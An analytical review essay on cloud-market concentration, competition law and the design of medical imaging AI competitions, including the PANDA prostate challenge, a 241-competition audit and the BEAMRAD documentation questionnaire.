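| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The top three have a combined 61 per cent of the market, seven points less than in Luitse's paper, but this may not be a real fall. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, gave them 67 per cent one quarter earlier. They are unlikely to have lost six points in three months, so the two totals probably use different definitions of the market. It is safer to compare figures within the table, where the combined share slipped from 62 to 61 per cent in a year. Over that year the whole market grew by 55 per cent, to $168 billion a quarter, and the three companies' quarterly cloud revenue rose from about $71 billion to $110 billion. Google gained on Amazon, but the three together are about as dominant as before.

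New competitors have smaller shares. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has 3 per cent. Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, have 2 per cent each. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation. Anthropic is also not fully independent of the leaders, since it gets much of its computing from Amazon and Google.

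Meanwhile, the leading companies have integrated further. Ramzanali (2025) describes how Google designs its own AI chips, owns the Gemini models, sells access to them, and uses them in its own products. In 2021 Google's supply chain ran from chips to developers' tools and ready-made services, and it now extends to people who use its search engine.

Van der Vlist and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the GPU market at over 80 per cent in 2024, and they describe Google's and Amazon's chips as partly a response to that dominance. Slawson, in the law journal article *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, describes how Nvidia used the promise of its scarce H100 chips to rent servers from Microsoft, Google and Oracle, then leased the servers to AI developers at a higher price. The cloud companies depended on a supplier that could set terms, roughly as Luitse says their own customers do. She names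 Nvidia and Oracle as companies researchers should study next.

### Switching and competition law

Competition authorities can demand the contracts and internal documents that Luitse could not see. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It concluded that competition was not working well, customers rarely switched, and technical differences and charges for moving data out made switching harder. It also objected to how Microsoft licensed its software for use on rival clouds. The CMA recommended considering special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. Its findings are much stronger evidence of lock-in than product pages, though they concern cloud services in general more than tools like SageMaker or Azure's designer.

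The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch to another provider and bans switching charges from January 2027. Providers of rented hardware have to help the customer get comparable results on the new cloud, while providers of development platforms and ready-made services mainly have to offer open interfaces and let customers export their data. The garden centres could therefore take their sales records with them but might still have to rebuild the model. In November 2025 the European Commission also began investigating whether AWS and Azure should face the stricter rules of the Digital Markets Act, which governs "gatekeepers" between businesses and their customers.

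Authorities have done less about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make switching clouds costlier for the developers and give the cloud companies sensitive information about them. Two months later, the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation.

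American law would also make it hard to stop a cloud company from cutting off a rival. Slawson sets out the test a court applied in a case against Facebook. The plaintiff must show that the dominant firm dealt with the rival before, still sells the same product to others, and is giving up short-term profit to harm competition. Some courts also require that harming the rival be the only conceivable reason for the refusal. If Microsoft had spare chips and refused to rent them to OpenAI's competitors, Slawson thinks the competitors would have an easy case. If Microsoft moved those chips to its own AI team and the team's model improved slightly, it could say it had wanted a better model, and it would probably win.

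The companies in Luitse's study wanted as many customers as possible, on terms they had written themselves. A law against refusing to deal does not cover that conduct.

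## Who sets the terms of AI competitions in medical imaging

Cloud companies set terms for their customers, and the organisers of AI competitions in medical imaging also set terms for the researchers who enter, usually in the hope of a prize or a publication. An organiser, such as a hospital or a professional society, chooses a task, for example outlining tumours in kidney scans. It releases scans on which experts have marked the right answers and keeps other scans hidden. Teams use the released scans to train models, which they then submit. The organiser scores the models on the hidden scans and ranks the teams on a leaderboard.

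Many competitions become benchmarks because researchers keep using the same data and scoring rule to compare new models long after the competition ends. The people who design a competition can therefore influence a field for years. Luitse and colleagues examined who these people are and what they decide in a study published online in 2024 and in print in 2025. It covers competitions on two platforms between January 2017 and May 2022. Kaggle, which Google bought in 2017, hosts competitions in all areas of AI and had over 10 million registered users in 2022. A research group at Radboud University Medical Centre in the Netherlands started the other platform, Grand Challenge, which hosts only medical imaging competitions and had about 70,000 registered users that year.

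Luitse and colleagues looked for infrastructural power, in Foucault's sense, on Kaggle and Grand Challenge. They read the platforms' rules and competition pages, then used leaderboards and user profiles to find out where participants lived and worked. They give a total of 118 competitions, but their counts for Kaggle (15) and Grand Challenge (105) add up to 120. The discrepancy is too small to affect the results. The small number of Kaggle competitions is a more important limitation of the findings about that platform.

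### What the platforms decide

The average budget for a competition on Kaggle ranged from $85,000 to $200,000, including prizes. Grand Challenge charged at least €5,000, plus the cost of computing and storage on Amazon's cloud, on which even this university-run platform depends. If a competition exceeded its cost estimate, Grand Challenge could reduce the number of models each participant could submit.

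A small hospital could therefore afford to run a competition, but probably not one that attracted many teams. Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, found that the median Kaggle competition had 1,347 teams, while the median competition at the main academic conferences had fewer than 20.

The platforms also shaped the tasks. Grand Challenge's application form had a fixed list of task types, image types and 20 body structures. The knee was the only part of the leg on the list, so someone planning a competition on foot fractures would have had no matching option. Luitse and colleagues fear that researchers who get used to such forms will neglect work that doesn't fit them, such as consulting patients about what a model should do. This extends the concern about narrowed research directions in the 2021 article. The argument would be more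 convincing with examples of proposals that Grand Challenge had turned down, because the list may just reflect what applicants usually ask for.

Kaggle had more influence over scoring. It offered organisers a list of popular metrics and charged extra for a custom one. The choice of metric can change who wins. Suppose a test set has 900 scans from one hospital and 100 from another. Model A is right on 95 per cent of the first hospital's scans and 60 per cent of the second's, or 91.5 per cent overall. Model B is right on 91 per cent at both. Ranking by overall accuracy puts model A first, although the second hospital would be much better off with model B.

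A single score decides the ranking on Kaggle, but an organiser who holds the hidden data can still break the results down by patient group afterwards. Luitse and colleagues, following earlier work on Kaggle's metrics, therefore go too far when they write that the platform leaves organisers no room for such a breakdown.

Half of the Kaggle competitions required participants to use Kaggle's own programming environment and limited how many hours a model could run. On Grand Challenge, running time depended on the organiser's budget. Luitse and colleagues point out that such limits favour some techniques over others and that richer organisers can offer more computing power. But limits also stop a team from winning just because it can afford to run a bigger model, which should help university groups with less computing power.

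### What organisers and participants bring

On Grand Challenge, 44 per cent of competitions involved segmenting MRI or CT scans, which means marking which parts of an image belong to an organ or tumour. An earlier study found that 70 per cent of competitions before 2018 were about segmentation. Luitse and colleagues think organisers choose segmentation partly because it attracts companies that develop clinical products.

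Most organisers were in the United States, Western Europe and China, and the researchers conclude that most of the patients were too. But patients may not be from the same place as the organiser. The organisers of AIROGS, a competition on detecting glaucoma, got about 113,000 images from an outside screening service, EyePACS, which had collected them at some 500 sites. The organisers described the patients as ethnically mixed. Other organisers mostly used "diversity" to mean a variety of scanners and image resolutions, and rarely gave patients' sex or race. The competition pages also lacked details of whether patients had consented to the use of their scans.

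Many participants on Grand Challenge were computer scientists and biomedical engineers at hospitals, while those on Kaggle more often called themselves data scientists and worked alone or for companies, few of them in healthcare. Some employers use Kaggle results as advertising. The software company H2O.ai, for example, promotes how many of its staff are "Grandmasters", Kaggle's title for its best competitors. Luitse and colleagues worry that people without medical training will miss mistakes in the labels. Their evidence about participants' backgrounds comes from job titles on user profiles, and they chose to sample people who had entered more than one competition, so it describes Kaggle's regulars better than its occasional entrants.

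### Prostate cancer and the PANDA challenge

In 2020 Radboud, the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden and Google Health ran a competition called PANDA on Kaggle, a platform Google also owns. The task was to grade prostate cancer from images of biopsies. Pathologists sort tumours into five grade groups by how the tissue looks under a microscope, and doctors use the grade to plan treatment. Pathologists often disagree on the grade, which is one reason to want software for the task.

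Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, report that 1,290 developers from 65 countries took part. A team came very close to the experts' grades within ten days. The measure was quadratically weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here O is the number of slides that the model graded i and the experts graded j, and E is the number expected by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. Because the formula squares the difference, an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one. A slide without cancer counts as grade 0, so the formula penalises overlooking a grade 1 tumour as much as mistaking grade 5 for grade 4. A patient might not think those errors equally serious. Every scoring rule involves a judgement about how serious each error is, and the teams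 had to build models to suit this one.

The full dataset had 12,625 slides. Luitse and colleagues describe it as a combined European and American dataset and object that its design treats patients from those places as representative of the world. In fact it was narrower than that for training and stricter for testing. All 10,616 slides that the teams could train on came from Radboud and Karolinska. After the competition, the organisers ran 15 teams' models on slides that the developers had never seen:

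| Test slides | Average agreement with experts (κ) |
|---|---|
| Radboud and Karolinska Institutet | 0.931 |
| United States (741 slides) | 0.862 |
| Karolinska University Hospital, Stockholm (330 slides) | 0.868 |

Agreement fell about as much on slides from another Swedish source as on the American ones. Other laboratories had prepared and scanned both sets, which may have mattered more than the patients' country. These results are good evidence that the models work on some patients outside the training data, but they don't show how well the models would work at a hospital in Lagos or Lima.

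The phrase about populations "across the world" that Luitse and colleagues criticise comes from a later review by other researchers. Bulten and colleagues claimed only that the models had generalised across the populations and laboratories in the study, and they called for clinical trials. They also warned that competitions can produce models that suit one dataset and fail elsewhere. The objection to the dataset's geography still holds, because scientists outside Europe also use European slides. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification*, a review of prostate cancer research, includes a grading system from India whose developers trained and tested it partly on Dutch and Swedish slides.

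PANDA also complicates the worry about data scientists and labels. Several of the best teams realised that some of the pathologists' grades were unreliable. They wrote software to find slides whose grade was far from the model's prediction, then removed or regraded them. So competitors can spot bad labels without a pathologist's help. But a grade may also be far from the prediction because the case is unusual, and someone with medical training would be better able to recognise such cases.

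### The case for competitions

Luitse and colleagues show who sets the conditions for research, but not that the resulting models harm patients. Showing harm would require studying the models in hospitals and comparing their errors across groups of patients.

Organisers argue that competitions do a lot of good. RSNA's *AI Challenges Fuel Innovation Beyond the Leaderboard*, from August 2026, describes the experience of the Radiological Society of North America, which runs its competitions on Kaggle. The society gathers scans from many countries, experts label them, and the data stay available afterwards. The best teams publish their code. Errol Colak, a Toronto radiologist who has helped organise several of the competitions, values the newcomers who would otherwise never have worked on medical images. Luitse and colleagues are troubled by these newcomers' lack of medical training. The two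 views are compatible if radiologists choose the problem and check the labels while outsiders build the models, but a lot then depends on how well the radiologists do this.

Felipe Kitamura, then training as a radiologist in Brazil, was on a team that came third in a 2017 competition on estimating children's bone age from X-rays, using data from the United States. The team knew that their model might not work elsewhere, so they tested it on patients at their own hospital, with good results. A test at one hospital can't establish whether models trained on American data generally work in other countries, but a team outside the rich countries could run this one only because the competition had been open to them. Kitamura says the attention from the competition also led to a job running a radiology practice's AI team.

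Even these supporters are disappointed by how little has reached patients. Ian Pan, who won the society's 2018 pneumonia competition, blames the many obstacles to putting a model into use, and notes that most of the models look for a single problem. *Systematic review of artificial intelligence competitions in radiology* (2025) is also favourable, but found too little information to judge clinical or commercial use. It covered 26 competitions, chosen partly for their substantial impact, so ordinary competitions probably achieve less. If few of the models are in use, few patients can have benefited from them directly or come to harm.

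### An audit of 241 competitions

The strongest support for the findings about geography comes from an audit that Reinke and colleagues published in December 2025. Grand Challenge's team helped start it, so some of the criticism comes from people who run competitions. The audit covers 241 competitions from 2018 to 2023, containing 458 tasks. Two people examined each competition independently, and a senior colleague settled disagreements.

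They recorded where the data came from. Seventy per cent of tasks used data from the United States, 16 per cent from China and 13 per cent from Germany. Only 1.3 per cent used data from South America and 1 per cent from Africa. Some tasks used data from several countries, but the median task used data from a single medical centre. The period and platforms overlap with those in the earlier study, so the two samples share many competitions. The audit is still a useful check because they counted the patients' countries directly.

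Segmentation was again the most common task, at 39 per cent. Reinke and colleagues note that doctors rarely outline organs by hand in routine care. They suggest organisers may choose problems that are easy to measure over those that matter most to patients. Compared with American clinical practice, MRI was 4.4 times overrepresented relative to CT and ultrasound. Hospitals that rely on cheaper ultrasound machines therefore get less out of the competitions.

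The audit also shows that organisers can keep control of data after a competition ends. Organisers made 81 per cent of datasets publicly available, but 38 per cent required registration and 20 per cent required the organiser's approval. Requiring approval can protect patients' privacy, but if the person who gives it changes jobs, others may be unable to get the data. Among the 398 tasks with licences clear enough to assess, 80 per cent had inconsistencies, such as different licences on the website and in the published paper. A cautious university or company might decide not to use such data.

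Some organisers have tried to widen the range of patients. The 2023 edition of BraTS, a long-running competition on brain tumours, added patients from sub-Saharan Africa, according to the *Challenges list* of a biomedical imaging conference. But the organisers tested each model only on the population it had trained on, so they could not learn whether a model trained on patients from elsewhere would work for African patients.

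### Checking how datasets are documented

Anyone concerned about which patients a dataset represents first needs to know who those patients are. For this purpose, Galanty, Luitse and colleagues (2024) developed BEAMRAD, a 45-item questionnaire presented in *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets*. Its items cover topics such as where and when the data were collected, which patients qualified, who labelled the images and on what instructions, what is missing, and what errors are likely. Missing data can hide a bias. If poorer patients skip follow-up visits more often, for example, a model will learn less about them.

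The researchers applied BEAMRAD to 37 public datasets from January 2019 to June 2023. Twenty came from Grand Challenge, of which 15 contained MRI scans and five contained photographs of the back of the eye. The other 17 came from a repository called PhysioNet and contained electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Nearly all the creators explained why they had made the dataset, and 34 of the 37 gave the location. Only 17 gave the dates of collection, seven described the dataset's limitations, and five provided enough information about missing data.

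Creators of medical imaging competitions have had detailed reporting guidelines since 2018, while PhysioNet had no specific guidelines for describing its datasets. Yet Galanty, Luitse and colleagues found no significant difference in how much information was reported for the imaging and heart datasets. The comparison is rough because there were so few datasets, but it suggests that guidelines achieve little unless someone enforces them. The researchers want Grand Challenge and PhysioNet to consider stricter rules for anyone who publishes a dataset there. This is consistent with Luitse's criticism of platforms for standardising research, because she objects to who sets the standards and what they leave out, and she would like platforms to use that power to improve research.

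BEAMRAD checks a dataset's documentation, not the data itself. A well-documented dataset can still contain patients from only one hospital. The researchers leave it to later work to measure whether better documentation produces better models. The tool has not become a standard either. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a 2026 review, found no established quality checklist for public imaging datasets used to train AI, and its authors put together their own.

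### Who decides that a model is good enough

Even when the data are fully described, someone must still decide whether a model is ready for use. In *The Politics of Machine-Learning Evaluation*, Hansen and Luitse (2024) propose three ways to study that decision. Researchers can examine how large platforms standardise testing, for example through Kaggle's list of metrics. They can trace how evaluation methods move from one field to another. For instance, developers at a Dutch medical centre where Luitse did fieldwork said that PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models, came with requirements that affected how they built and tested theirs. Or researchers can observe how people in one workplace make the decision.

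Hansen has done this at the BBC, where data scientists made visual tools so that editorial staff could comment on a system's output. The tools made some features of the system easy to see and hid others. In an earlier case, a news organisation decided not to use a system for recommending articles, mainly because an editor felt a duty to protect the public interest rather than because the system made poor predictions. Hansen and Luitse use these cases to illustrate a research agenda. The cases show that factors other than accuracy can be decisive, but not how often they are.

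The *Digital Society* collection grew out of a workshop in Amsterdam in November 2023. In *CfP Topical Collection in Digital Society*, Luitse (2024) invited papers on topics from data labelling to the analysis of errors. NomadIT's programme for a roundtable with five contributors, *The politics of machine learning (ML) evaluation*, includes Théophile Lenoir on measuring AI's environmental footprint, Louis Ravn on artificially generated test data, and Nanna Bonde Thylstrup on public services. According to a related abstract on a University of Amsterdam website, evaluation in public services has to go beyond fixed rules and take account of local conditions and professional expertise.

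Claudia Aradau's contribution is about why it is hard to contest a system by pointing out its errors or biases. This is a difficulty for BEAMRAD, which is meant to help people find biases. A developer who learns that a model fails on some patients can collect more data, retrain it and report a better score, and the hospital may never ask whether it wanted the model in the first place.
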